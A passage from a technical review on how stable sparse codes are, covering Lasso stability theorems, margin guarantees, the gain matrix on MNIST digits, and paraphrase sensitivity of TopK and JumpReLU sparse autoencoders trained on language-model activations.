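Gao, Tsang and colleagues reported a strong result on 15 Scenes, where plain sparse coding had reached 80.3%, and Chia and colleagues reported that the method outperforms sparse coding in image classification. These results support the idea that similar codes for similar patches help a classifier, but accuracy is an indirect measure of stability because max pooling hides many changes in individual codes. If one patch switches to another dictionary vector, the pooled weight on the original vector stays the same as long as another patch in the region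 has an equally large weight on it. Each of the sixteen smallest regions of a 300-by-300 image holds about 80 patches. When someone examines the code of a single token in a language model, no pooling hides these changes.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

While these methods were being developed, a theorem seemed to show that no method could be both sparse and stable. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) concluded in *Robust Regression and Lasso* that "sparsity and algorithmic stability contradict each other". They prove this for the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the weights, and refer to a companion paper for other algorithms that encourage sparsity.

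Their definition of stability concerns the training data. An algorithm learns weights from $n$ examples, each with some feature values and a target. Learning again without one of the examples gives a second set of weights, whose loss on a test example may differ from that of the first. The uniform stability bound is the largest possible difference over all training sets, removed examples and test examples. With a penalty on the squared weights (Tikhonov regularisation), this bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but for the Lasso it need not shrink at all.

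The proof duplicates every feature and then adds one example on which the copies differ. In the smallest case, the first example has feature values (1, 1) and target 1, and the second has feature values (0, 1) and target 0. With $\lambda = 0.2$ in the squared-error objective, the best weights are (0.9, 0), which correctly predict 0 for the second example. Without that example, the two features are identical, so any split of the total weight of 0.9 is optimal. A solver may return (0, 0.9), which predicts 0.9 for the removed example. Xu and colleagues show that in general the change can be as large as the worst error the Lasso could make with the original features on any example whose target is zero.

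The proof uses a tie, but near-duplicate features cause the same problem without one. If the second feature is 1.01 instead of 1 in the first example, each case has a single best answer. The weights are (0.899, 0.001) with the second example and (0, 0.892) without it.

The same numbers can describe sparse coding. The list of targets, (1, 0), becomes the dense vector, and the two features become the dictionary vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). Each training example is then one coordinate, so removing an example deletes that coordinate from the input and from every dictionary vector. Here, deleting the second coordinate makes two clearly different dictionary vectors identical. Moving the input slightly while keeping the dictionary fixed is a much milder change. Going from (1, 0) to (1, 0.02) changes the code only from (0.90, 0) to (0.88, 0.02).

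The theorem compares predictions on a test example, not codes or active sets, and it describes the worst case over all possible data. So it doesn't show that sparse codes must be unstable, and it doesn't conflict with the proof by Meng and colleagues that L1 codes are Lipschitz continuous.

### A margin that protects the active set

Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, studied a third kind of change, in which the input stays the same and the dictionary changes slightly. They asked how well a classifier trained on sparse codes performs on new data when training also adjusts the dictionary. Their answer depends on whether a small adjustment to the dictionary can produce very different codes.

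Their margin starts from the condition for an optimal L1 code. If the squared error in the objective carries a factor of ½, every active dictionary vector has an inner product with the reconstruction error $e$ of exactly $\lambda$ in absolute value. Inactive ones have at most $\lambda$. The difference

$$\lambda - |d_j \cdot e|$$

is therefore zero for an active dictionary vector, and for an inactive one it measures how far that vector is from entering the code. The $s$-margin is the $(s+1)$-th smallest of these differences.

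For example, suppose $\lambda = 0.10$ and five dictionary vectors have differences of 0, 0, 0.001, 0.04 and 0.07. The first two are active and the third is close to becoming active. The 2-margin is only 0.001, but the 3-margin is 0.04. Mehta and Gray allow $s$ to be larger than the number of active entries so that one borderline vector doesn't ruin the guarantee. In their experiments, making $s$ slightly larger was enough to give margins that were not too small.

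Their main stability theorem has three ingredients: a margin above $\tau$, a dictionary change of size at most $\varepsilon$, and a number $\mu$. This $\mu$ is the squared smallest singular value over all sets of $s$ dictionary vectors, before and after the change. If $\varepsilon \le \tau^2\lambda/43$, the dictionary vectors outside the protected group of $s$ stay inactive, and the code moves by at most

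$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\sqrt{s}}{\lambda\mu}.$$

The active set can still change within the group. In the example, the third dictionary vector may enter, but the fourth and fifth can't.

A second theorem guarantees that the active set stays exactly the same, under stricter conditions. Every inactive dictionary vector must have a difference above $\tau$, and every active weight must also exceed $\tau$ in absolute value, so that none is close to zero. Under these conditions, the permitted change grows in proportion to $\tau$ instead of $\tau^2$.

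The guarantees cover only tiny changes to the dictionary. With $\lambda = 0.10$ and $\tau = 0.04$, the first theorem allows a change of less than four millionths if the dictionary vectors have length at most 1. With $s = 2$ and $\mu = 0.2$, the second allows roughly a hundred times as much, still well under a thousandth. Real codes may well remain stable under larger changes, since both theorems describe the worst case.

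The same margin gives a much stronger guarantee when the dictionary is fixed and the input moves. The reconstruction error of an L1 code is the point closest to $x$ in the set of vectors whose inner products with all dictionary vectors are at most $\lambda$ in absolute value. That set is convex, so moving $x$ moves the error by at most the same distance. If the dictionary vectors have length at most 1, their inner products with the error also change by at most that distance. An inactive dictionary vector with a margin of 0.04 therefore stays inactive until the input has moved by at least 0.04. This argument relies on the L1 objective, so it doesn't apply to TopK autoencoders, whose margins come up in the case on paraphrases.

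## Handwritten digits: why a small distortion moves the code so far

A margin keeps inactive dictionary vectors out of an L1 code, but the weights on the active ones can still change a lot. Luther and Seung (2022) measured this effect in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, using MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Relative to the change in the pixels, slightly warping a digit changed its code more than taking a small step from it towards a different image.

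### Warps, swaps and noise

An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a vector of 784 numbers. Luther and Seung used the L1 objective to learn 784 dictionary vectors from 50,000 digits at each of five penalties from 0.03 to 3.0. They then froze each dictionary and ran an iterative solver for up to 200,000 steps, until the codes were almost exactly optimal. The reconstructions closely resembled the originals. Neither an inaccurate encoder nor a large reconstruction error can therefore explain what they found.

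The researchers who coded image descriptors partly attributed instability to having more dictionary vectors than coordinates. Here both numbers are 784, but the digits occupy fewer dimensions because the border of each image is blank.

The sensitivity of a code is the length of its change divided by the length of the change in the image, $\lVert \Delta z \rVert / \lVert \Delta x \rVert$. Luther and Seung calculated it for extremely small changes in three kinds of direction. For noise, they drew a random number for every pixel. For a swap, they took the direction from the image to another randomly chosen image, usually of a different digit. For a warp, they laid a 5-by-5 grid over the image, randomly shifted its points by about a quarter of a pixel, and moved the pixels between them to match.

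Over 4,000 samples, the codes were most sensitive to warps, less to swaps and least to noise. They were more sensitive to warps than to swaps at all five penalties. The raw pixels have a sensitivity of exactly 1 to any change, so the difference comes from the sparse coding. The hidden layer of a small network trained to classify the digits was instead more sensitive to swaps than to warps.

These are ratios, so they don't mean that a slight warp moves the code further in total than replacing the whole image would. Luther and Seung say larger changes gave qualitatively similar results, but they don't show those data.

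### The gain matrix

The mechanism follows from the condition behind Mehta and Gray's margin, that every active dictionary vector has an inner product of $\pm\lambda$ with the reconstruction error. If $D_+$ contains the active vectors as columns, $z_+$ their weights and $s$ the signs of those weights, the condition is

$$D_+^\top (x - D_+ z_+) = \lambda s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_+ = (D_+^\top D_+)^{-1}\big(D_+^\top x - \lambda s\big).$$

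As long as the active set and the signs stay the same, the term with $\lambda s$ is constant. A change in the image then changes the code by

$$\Delta z_+ = G\,\Delta x, \qquad G = (D_+^\top D_+)^{-1} D_+^\top .$$

Luther and Seung call $G$ the gain matrix. It gives the weights that ordinary least squares would use to rebuild $\Delta x$ from the active vectors. The penalty $\lambda$ doesn't appear in $G$, so the L1 codes in the worked example were as far apart as the exact two-entry codes.

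*LASSO reloaded* (Berk, Brugiapaglia and Hoheisel, 2022) proves that this matrix is the derivative of the code if the active vectors are linearly independent and no inactive vector is exactly at the threshold for entering. Most images meet the second condition. *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (Tibshirani and Taylor, 2011) shows that almost every input has a neighbourhood in which the active set doesn't change. But the result doesn't give the size of that neighbourhood, which could be smaller than any warp a person would notice.

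The formula also requires a unique code. Having no two dictionary vectors identical or opposite doesn't guarantee this, although Luther and Seung argue that it does for their codes. For example, (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8) have the same sum as (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, −0.6, 0.8), so the vector (0, 0, 1) has several equally good L1 codes over these four. Their second argument, that the active vectors are linearly independent, does establish uniqueness away from the threshold.

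Tibshirani and Taylor prove that the reconstruction from an L1 code never moves further than the input does. Two similar digits therefore have similar reconstructions even when their codes are far apart.

### How mild overlaps add up

If the image changes by $\varepsilon(d_1 - d_2)$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are active vectors with overlap $c$, the code moves by $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ and the image by $\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2c}$. The gain is the ratio of these distances, $1/\sqrt{1-c}$, which is the factor $1/\sigma$ from the worked example. Along $d_1$ alone the gain is 1. With just these two vectors active, the gain along their sum is $1/\sqrt{1+c}$, so the code amplifies the difference between overlapping vectors and shrinks their shared component.

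Overlapping pairs of vectors don't by themselves explain the sensitivity on MNIST. Luther and Seung examined one digit whose code had 122 active vectors. The smallest singular value of those vectors was 0.158, so the largest possible gain was 1/0.158, or 6.33. A single pair would need an overlap of 0.975 to produce that gain. The largest overlap among the active vectors was about 0.6, which would produce a gain of 1.6.

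The rest comes from combinations of many vectors. Take a chain of 13 dictionary vectors of length 1 in which neighbours have an overlap of 0.5 and all other pairs are perpendicular. Add them up with alternating weights of 1 and −1. The squared length of the sum is 13, minus 1 for each of the 12 neighbouring pairs, which leaves 1. The list of weights has length $\sqrt{13} = 3.6$, so moving the image by 1 in this direction moves the code by 3.6. Making the weights smaller towards the ends of the chain improves the cancellation further. For a chain of $n$ vectors, the smallest singular value is $\sqrt{1-\cos(\pi/(n+1))}$:

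| Vectors in the chain | Largest overlap | Smallest singular value | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.1 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 0.158 | 6.3 |

Thirteen vectors with ordinary overlaps are enough to match the digit's gain. The image direction with the highest gain looked like fine-grained noise, as expected when many strokes nearly cancel, although the real active set is not a neat chain.

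The largest overlap is therefore a poor measure of how sensitive a code can be. The bound behind the classical uniqueness condition, which *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property* (2012) also describes, can rule out complete cancellation among 122 vectors only if every overlap is below 1/121, or about 0.008. A better way to find the gain of a particular code is to calculate the singular values of its active vectors.

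### Why warps hit the sensitive directions

Each singular value $\sigma_i$ of the active vectors belongs to one direction in the image space, with gain $1/\sigma_i$. If a share $p_i$ of an image change's squared length lies along direction $i$, then

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta z\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta x\rVert^2} = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Even a small share of the distortion along a high-gain direction matters. If 10% of its squared length lies along the direction with a gain of 6.33, that part alone gives a sensitivity of 2.

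Random noise spreads its squared length equally, on average, across all 784 directions. Only 122 of them have any gain for this digit, so 84% of that squared length has no effect on the code. The direction with the highest gain may look like noise, but random noise has only 1/784 of its squared length there on average.

Swaps and warps both lie mostly within the directions that affect the code, but warps have more of their length along the high-gain ones. Luther and Seung trace this to the dictionary, whose vectors resemble pieces of digits. Strongly overlapping pairs are often slightly shifted copies of the same stroke. Subtracting one from the other leaves a light band next to a dark one, which is the change that a small shift of a stroke makes to an image. In ten such pairs, positive and negative pixels were nearly balanced in the differences but not in the vectors, so adding a difference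 moves ink instead of mostly adding or removing it, as a single vector does.

These near-copies are useful in a learned dictionary because a pen stroke can be anywhere, but the dictionary contains it in only a limited number of positions. The code represents a position in between by mixing neighbouring copies, so when the stroke moves slightly, the weights shift from one copy to the next.

Swaps have less effect partly because they subtract the original image. For the digit that Luther and Seung examined, the direction with the lowest nonzero gain looked like a blurred version of the digit itself, and its gain was about one-twentieth of the largest. The relative change in a code can therefore be larger than the sensitivity suggests. If an image lay entirely along the lowest-gain direction, a 1% change along the highest-gain direction would change its code by about 20%, ignoring the shrinkage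 from the penalty.

### Why the restricted isometry property doesn't help

Luther and Seung report that some colleagues expected a result from compressed sensing to rule out this sensitivity. Compressed sensing recovers a sparse list of numbers from a smaller number of measurements, each a weighted sum of those numbers. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, defined the property in question. In the notation used here, a dictionary has the restricted isometry property for codes with at most $S$ active entries if

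$$(1-\delta_S)\lVert z\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta_S)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every such code, with $\delta_S$ below 1. The left-hand inequality says that no sparse combination cancels too much. The smallest singular value of any $S$ dictionary vectors is then at least $\sqrt{1-\delta_S}$, so the gain is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\delta_S}$.

The property would solve the problem, but the dictionary doesn't have it. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives a recovery theorem for codes with $k$ active entries that requires $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.41. This condition limits the gain to 1.31 and the ratio of the largest to the smallest squared singular value of any active set to 2.4. For the digit with 122 active vectors, that ratio is about 400. Rescaling the dictionary can't fix this, because it multiplies all the singular values by the same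 number.

In compressed sensing, an engineer chooses the measurements, often at random, so that the property is likely to hold. Sparse coding learns its dictionary from images, and the L1 objective does not directly penalise overlap. For comparison, 122 random vectors in 784 dimensions would typically have singular values between about 0.61 and 1.39, which gives a largest gain of about 1.65.

Even those random vectors exceed the factor of 2.4, so the code's length is part of the problem. For random dictionaries with twice as many vectors as coordinates, Candes and Tao's guarantee covers only about two active entries per 10,000 dictionary vectors. In their simulations, exact recovery worked until about 17% of the entries were active, and they call their bounds overly pessimistic. Failing the condition therefore doesn't prove that codes are unstable, but the digit's small singular value is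 direct evidence of instability.

A single active set can show that a dictionary lacks the restricted isometry property, but confirming that a dictionary has it is much harder. *On the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2011) notes that methods based on overlap between dictionary elements can't certify it for codes with many more active entries than the square root of the number of coordinates, which is 28 for MNIST.

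### What the sensitivity does to a classifier

Luther and Seung then used the codes to classify digits. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new image the label of the closest labelled one, so it depends on distances. It reached 97.5% accuracy on raw pixels. It did worse on sparse codes at every number of labels they tried, from 1 to 3,000 per digit. Comparing codes by cosine similarity, which ignores their length, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

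With a linear classifier, sparse codes did slightly worse than pixels when there were fewer than 10 labels per digit, and better when there were more. A linear classifier can learn to ignore the unstable combinations of weights, but it needs enough examples to find them.

The sparse codes never did better than the output of a two-layer network with random weights. Luther and Seung conclude that sparse coding helps a linear classifier only by making the digits easier to separate, which random features do too. But their random network has 7,840 outputs, ten times as many as the sparse code, so its linear classifier had ten times as many weights. A random network with the same number of outputs as the sparse code would have been a fairer comparison.

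The drop in nearest-neighbour accuracy fits the sensitivity explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because nobody removed the high-gain directions and measured the accuracy again. Later work shows that the drop is avoidable. *Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Yun and colleagues, 2022) adds a step to sparse coding that learns how dictionary vectors relate to each other, and reports 99.3% accuracy on MNIST with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The codes evidently keep the information about the digit, even though the distances between them reflect it poorly.

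### Robust to noise and to some attacks

The sensitivity of sparse codes seems to conflict with their reputation for robustness. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary image classifiers with ones whose first layer computes a sparse code. The networks had equal numbers of trainable weights and similar accuracy. An attack changed each image step by step until the network was 90% confident in a randomly chosen wrong label. On MNIST and on small grey-scale photographs, fooling the two-layer networks with a sparse first layer took larger changes on average in all but one comparison. On MNIST, the altered images also looked more like the wrong digit.

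Both findings can be true because they concern different changes and different outputs. Luther and Seung point out that attacks on ordinary networks tend to look like noise, most of which a sparse code ignores. Paiton and colleagues also measured the classifier's answer, which can stay the same while the code changes. If a small shift of a stroke changes two weights by $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, a classifier that gives both latents equal weight gives the same answer. Someone who reads the code as an explanation looks at the two weights separately, so the changes don't cancel out for them.

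### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

The gain matrix describes exact L1 codes, but an SAE computes its code with one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder can't recover every sparse code correctly, even when the dictionary has the restricted isometry property and the codes are recoverable in principle. The linear map's scores can vary in only as many dimensions as the dense vector has, and the nonlinearity can't make up for this in every case.

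A ReLU autoencoder's gain within one active set therefore depends on its encoder weights and can be much lower than the gain of an L1 code. In the worked example, with an overlap of 0.8, suppose the encoder scores each latent by its inner product with its dictionary vector. A change in the input along $d_1 - d_2$ then moves the code by only 0.45 times the size of the change, compared with 2.24 times for an L1 code, but the reconstruction reproduces only 20% of the change. If the active vectors are linearly independent, only the code change given by the gain matrix reproduces the input change exactly. So an autoencoder with overlapping active vectors can avoid the high gain only by reconstructing some input changes inaccurately.

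The analysis also leaves out jumps between active sets, which can make a TopK or JumpReLU code change abruptly.

Vision SAEs have a similar problem with neighbouring patches of one image. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found that different latents often explain adjacent patches of the same object, leaving holes in the area where a latent should be active. They attribute this to the training objective, which codes every patch separately. Their method, which resembles Laplacian sparse coding, splits each patch's code into a part that should agree with the neighbouring patches and a part for local details such as edges. On synthetic data, it recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On real activations from the vision model DINOv2, its latents matched whole objects and regions better, but reconstruction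 got worse, mostly in the fine detail.

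## Paraphrases and the cutoff in TopK autoencoders

In text, the closest equivalent of two neighbouring image patches is a sentence and its paraphrase. If a latent stands for part of a sentence's meaning, it should stay active when someone rewords the sentence. In TopK autoencoders for GPT-2, many latents don't stay active, and allowing more latents to be active makes this worse.

### Feature sensitivity

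A label based on texts that activate a latent doesn't show how often the latent is inactive on other texts that fit the label equally well. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define feature sensitivity as the probability that a latent is active on texts similar to the ones that activate it. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a latent, asked for ten new ones of the same kind, and counted how many of the new ones activated it. They didn't give the model a written description, because an inaccurate one would make a good latent look insensitive.

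Their main result is that sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. In public JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, the average was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. In one of the largest autoencoders, 82 of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores were active on half or fewer of the new texts. Poor test texts don't seem to be the cause, since human raters found 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its activating snippets, compared with 83% for real activating snippets. However, the averages leave out 51% of the sampled latents at the smallest dictionary size and 79% at the largest, mostly because they were active too rarely or needed more context than a short snippet provides.

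### More active latents, less reliable rare ones

Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, narrow the definition to paraphrases. For them, the sensitivity of latent $i$ is

$$S_i = \Pr\big[\,i \text{ is active on } x' \;\big|\; i \text{ is active on } x\,\big],$$

where $x'$ is a paraphrase of the text $x$. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked by hand that each one kept the meaning. They ran both versions through GPT-2 small, averaged the layer 8 activations over all tokens of a text, and encoded the average with a TopK autoencoder.

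They trained autoencoders with 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents, each with $k$ set to 32, 64 and 128. For rare latents, sensitivity averaged over the three widths fell steadily as $k$ rose:

| Active latents (k) | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a gap under 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

The last column concerns the scores around the cutoff. Width hardly affected the averages, which were 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from the narrowest to the widest. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 reduced squared error at the largest width from 1.35 to 0.89, but it also made the rare latents less reliable.

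"Rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. In the widest autoencoder with $k = 128$, 2,599 latents are rare in this sense, but about 8,800 of the 11,892 latents that were ever active are even rarer, and the sensitivity figures exclude them. The absolute level of sensitivity is also uncertain, because it is 0.585 in one table and 0.454 in another for what seems to be the same baseline, with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of $k$, although the comparison across $k$ uses the same procedure throughout.

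A larger $k$ also changes which latents enter the average. A code with 128 active latents includes many weak ones that a code with 32 would leave out, and weak latents drop out more easily. The average could therefore fall even if no individual latent became less reliable. The latents themselves may also get worse. In experiments on synthetic data, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that autoencoders with too many active latents learn some latents that mix several features, while in those with too few, every latent mixes features.

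Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with sensitivity rising slightly as more latents were active at a fixed width. The two results may be compatible. Tian and colleagues mostly used the snippets that activate a latent most strongly, and a looser cutoff makes it easier for a similar text to activate that latent too. Huang and colleagues count every active latent, including those that barely made it into the code, and a looser cutoff admits more of those.

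### The gap at the cutoff

Huang and colleagues trace the loss to the scores around the cutoff. They measure how crowded it is by the gap between the lowest score that TopK keeps and the highest one it rejects:

$$m(x) = a_{(k)}(x) - a_{(k+1)}(x),$$

where $a_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score. A small gap means that a slight shift in the scores can swap those two latents. Inputs with a gap under 0.01 became much more common as $k$ rose, but width again made little difference.

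That pattern fits their explanation, but the gap can't account for the size of the loss. Swapping the 128th latent for the 129th changes one entry and leaves a Jaccard overlap of 127/129, or 0.98. In other comparisons, more small gaps did not mean lower sensitivity. Training the widest autoencoder on 10 million activations instead of 200,000 reduced the share of inputs with a small gap from 66.5% to 54.0%, but the sensitivity of rare latents also fell, from 0.793 to 0.585. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, 74% of inputs had a small gap, but sensitivity was 0.93.

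A latent's own margin is more informative. For an active latent, this is its score minus the highest rejected score, so a latent near the top of the ranking has a large margin even if the cutoff is crowded. Huang and colleagues sorted the selected latents by margin into eight groups of equal size and recorded how many were inactive on the paraphrase:

| Margin on the source text | Drop rate | Average rank, source | Average rank, paraphrase |
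|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.156 | 94.1% | 120 | 156 |
| 0.156 to 0.337 | 89.6% | 104 | 133 |
| 0.337 to 0.561 | 83.0% | 88 | 120 |
| 0.561 to 0.875 | 67.7% | 72 | 99 |
| 0.875 to 1.31 | 44.7% | 56 | 80 |
| 1.31 to 2.1 | 20.3% | 41 | 57 |
| 2.1 to 4.47 | 8.0% | 26 | 38 |
| 4.47 to 62.3 | 0.6% | 10 | 13 |

Some of this trend is expected by definition, because a latent leaves the top 128 exactly when the paraphrase reduces its margin by more than the original margin. Latents with smaller margins should therefore drop out more often. Less obviously, paraphrases often reduce margins by a large amount. Latents with margins between 0.561 and 0.875 still dropped out in two thirds of cases, although those margins are more than fifty times the 0.01 considered a small gap.

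The latents in the bottom two rows, about a quarter of those selected, dropped out in only 4% of cases. Someone who reads only the strongest 30 or so latents of such a code would therefore get a fairly stable explanation.

### Loss by rank and loss by sign

These autoencoders apply a ReLU after selecting the top 128 scores, so a latent can become inactive in two ways. Suppose a latent has a score of 0.30 and rank 100 on the source text. If its score on the paraphrase is still 0.30 but its rank is 140, the evidence for it hasn't changed, but it is no longer selected because other latents scored higher. If its rank is 120 but its score is −0.05, it is still selected, but the evidence for it has gone and the ReLU sets it to zero.

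With a large $k$, the lowest selected score is often negative, so the distinction matters. Li covers both cases by measuring a selected latent's margin from the larger of zero and the highest rejected score. Huang and colleagues define both kinds of loss and say they report them separately, but they don't separate them in any table.

The table of margins seems to mix them. It covers 37,756 latents, almost exactly 295 text pairs times 128 places, so it includes nearly every selected latent, even those whose score on the source text was already zero or negative. Such a latent was never active, but it can still count as a drop.

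The average ranks support the same conclusion. In the third row, 83% of the latents were inactive on the paraphrase, although their average rank there was 120, inside the top 128. If all the inactive ones had fallen below the cutoff, nearly all would have had to land only a few places below it. More likely, many stayed in the top 128 but had scores of zero or less. The drop rate of 94.1% therefore probably overstates how often a truly active latent disappears.

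The researchers' other measure shows a weaker relation between margin and dropping. In pairs of one latent that dropped and one that stayed, the dropped latent had the smaller margin 73% of the time, whereas the eight groups in the table imply about 90%. The measured figure was between 75% and 85% for six other layers of GPT-2. Margins therefore help predict which latents will drop, but probably not as well as the table suggests.

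One example shows how hard it is to interpret a single case. The source text reads "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language", and the paraphrase reads "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers." Latent 335 had rank 128 on the source, the last place available, with a margin of 0.022. On the paraphrase it fell to rank 155, outside the top 128, so at least 27 latents that had scored below it now scored above it. But Huang and colleagues warn that the latents in these examples often had a negative score on the source text. If latent 335 did, its weight was zero both times and the code lost nothing. The gap for this sentence was also 0.022, so it doesn't count as an input with a small gap.

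Paraphrases can also switch off latents in a JumpReLU autoencoder, where latents aren't ranked and don't compete for a fixed number of places. Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a public JumpReLU autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B and found that latents dropped in about 24% of 9,174 cases. The rate was 61.8% among latents closest to their threshold and 1.5% among those furthest from it.

### Pairwise rank stabilisation

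Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem during training. Their method, pairwise rank stabilisation, adds a second loss to the usual squared error, computed from pairs of texts:

1. Encode the source text and list the latents that are active on it.
2. Score all latents on the paraphrase, and take the eight that rank just below the cutoff. With $k = 128$, these are ranks 129 to 136.
3. Combine those eight scores into one number $B$, a smooth average that leans towards the highest of them.
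4. Penalise every latent from step 1 whose score on the paraphrase isn't at least 0.01 above $B$.

For a source-active latent $i$, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\; 0.01 - (a_i(x') - B)\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.004.$$

If $B$ is 0.30 and the latent scores 0.25 on the paraphrase, the maximum is 0.06, and training will raise the latent's score or lower those of its competitors. If the latent scores 0.31 or above, the penalty is zero. The penalty only protects a latent's rank, so if $B$ is negative, a latent can have a negative score, avoid the penalty and still be inactive.

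The researchers compared several training losses on 148 pairs, using the widest autoencoder with $k = 128$:

| Training | Rare sensitivity | Inputs with a gap under 0.01 | Squared error | Latents ever active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0.585 | 54.0% | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| With rank stabilisation | 0.707 | 54.4% | 0.888 | 96.7% |
| With paraphrase consistency | 0.655 | 53.7% | 0.886 | 96.6% |
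| With wider gaps on all inputs | 0.428 | 26.8% | 3.584 | 73.2% |

They chose the settings for rank stabilisation on these same pairs, so a separate collection of 1,712 pairs is a fairer test. On that collection, rare sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with the same small increase in squared error. The standard errors across training runs were about 0.01, so the gain isn't due to the random seed.

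Widening the gap on every input halved the share of inputs with a small gap, as intended. But it also quadrupled the squared error, left more than a quarter of the latents never active, and made rare latents less reliable. A wide gap on each of two paraphrases doesn't ensure that the same latents are above the gap on both.

Paraphrase consistency is a simpler loss that encourages the same latents to be active for both texts overall, much as Laplacian sparse coding pulled the codes of similar image patches together. It produced more than half the gain of rank stabilisation. Correcting the order at the cutoff therefore helps, but much of the improvement does not require it.

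The repair did little for other language models. Sensitivity rose from 0.929 to 0.946 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell from 0.647 to 0.639 on Gemma 2 9B, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the repair can help more where more inputs have a small gap. Gemma fits this explanation, with a small gap on 19% of inputs. But Qwen has more such inputs than GPT-2 and gained much less, perhaps because Qwen's rare latents were already reliable.

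Even on GPT-2, the gain may not mean that latents follow the meaning better. In a further check, the researchers compared how often a rare latent stayed active on the correct paraphrase and on a paraphrase of an unrelated text. Rank stabilisation raised the first figure from 0.690 to 0.755 and the second from 0.452 to 0.507, so the difference between them grew by only one percentage point. Most of the gain in this check could come from rare latents being active more readily on any text.

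The baseline of 0.452 is also surprisingly high, given that these latents are active on at most 5% of individual activations. A latent that is active on one text is active on an unrelated text almost half the time. Averaging over a whole text probably contributes, since it mixes the content of up to 64 tokens. The average also differs from the single-token activations used to train the autoencoder, so the results may not carry over to codes read one token at a time.

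### What a paraphrase changes besides the code

A paraphrase changes the dense vector as well as the words, so a dropped latent is evidence of instability only if the two vectors were close. Huang and colleagues don't report how close the vectors were and didn't compare paraphrases with other changes to the vector of the same size. It's therefore unclear from their drop rates whether the autoencoder is unstable or the language model represents the two sentences differently.

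The comparison across $k$ is more reliable because every autoencoder received the same GPT-2 vectors for the same pairs, so a difference in dense distance can't explain why sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497. But some of the latents lost at the higher setting may have tracked real differences between the sentences.

Some latents should switch off in a paraphrase. For example, a latent for the phrase "one of those" should switch off in the BIGBANG paraphrase, and keeping it active would make the code less accurate. Huang and colleagues accept that some infrequent latents may represent vocabulary or syntax. Separating these cases requires pairs of texts that differ in a known way. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) does this by comparing active latents between texts that differ only in wording, only in language or only in script. Serbian is useful for the script comparison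 because people write it in both the Cyrillic and the Latin alphabet.

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid averaging over tokens by always reading the code at the same word. They tested 27 public ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders on 1,000 prompts. Adding punctuation switched off 18.7% of the active latents on average, and replacing an unimportant word, such as one first name with another, switched off 13.3%. Adding an irrelevant sentence or a new format around the prompt switched off 45% to 49%. Punctuation had a larger effect than replacing a word, even though an extra comma, unlike an extra adjective, barely changes what a phrase means.

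They also found evidence that much of this change starts in the language model. When they prevented later tokens in the small model Pythia-70M from attending to the inserted text, the response of the latents they tracked fell to 5.5% of its original size for irrelevant sentences and to 9.6% for distracting instructions. So the change in the code mostly reflected a change that the added text had made to the dense vector. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that small, deliberately chosen edits to a text can also change the active set.

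Changing the activations directly avoids the uncertainty about what a rewording does. When Li reduced the weight of one latent by 10% and let the language model compute the next layer, the active set of that layer's TopK autoencoder changed in 19% to 25% of cases. Removing the latent changed it in 74% to 89%. These figures include any change, even a single swap between two weak latents.

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the dense vector fixed and encodes it twice, adding random noise to the scores before the selection, both in training and afterwards. At the lowest noise level, the two active sets had a Jaccard overlap of 0.29 with TopK and 0.71 with JumpReLU, with roughly the same number of active latents. Even that noise was at least 80 times the typical gap at the cutoff of an ordinary TopK autoencoder, so the overlap doesn't indicate how much of a code a paraphrase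 would change. But the lower overlap with TopK does suggest that fixing the number of active latents makes the active set more fragile than giving each latent its own threshold.

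## Adding an adjective: "shovel" and "yellow shovel"

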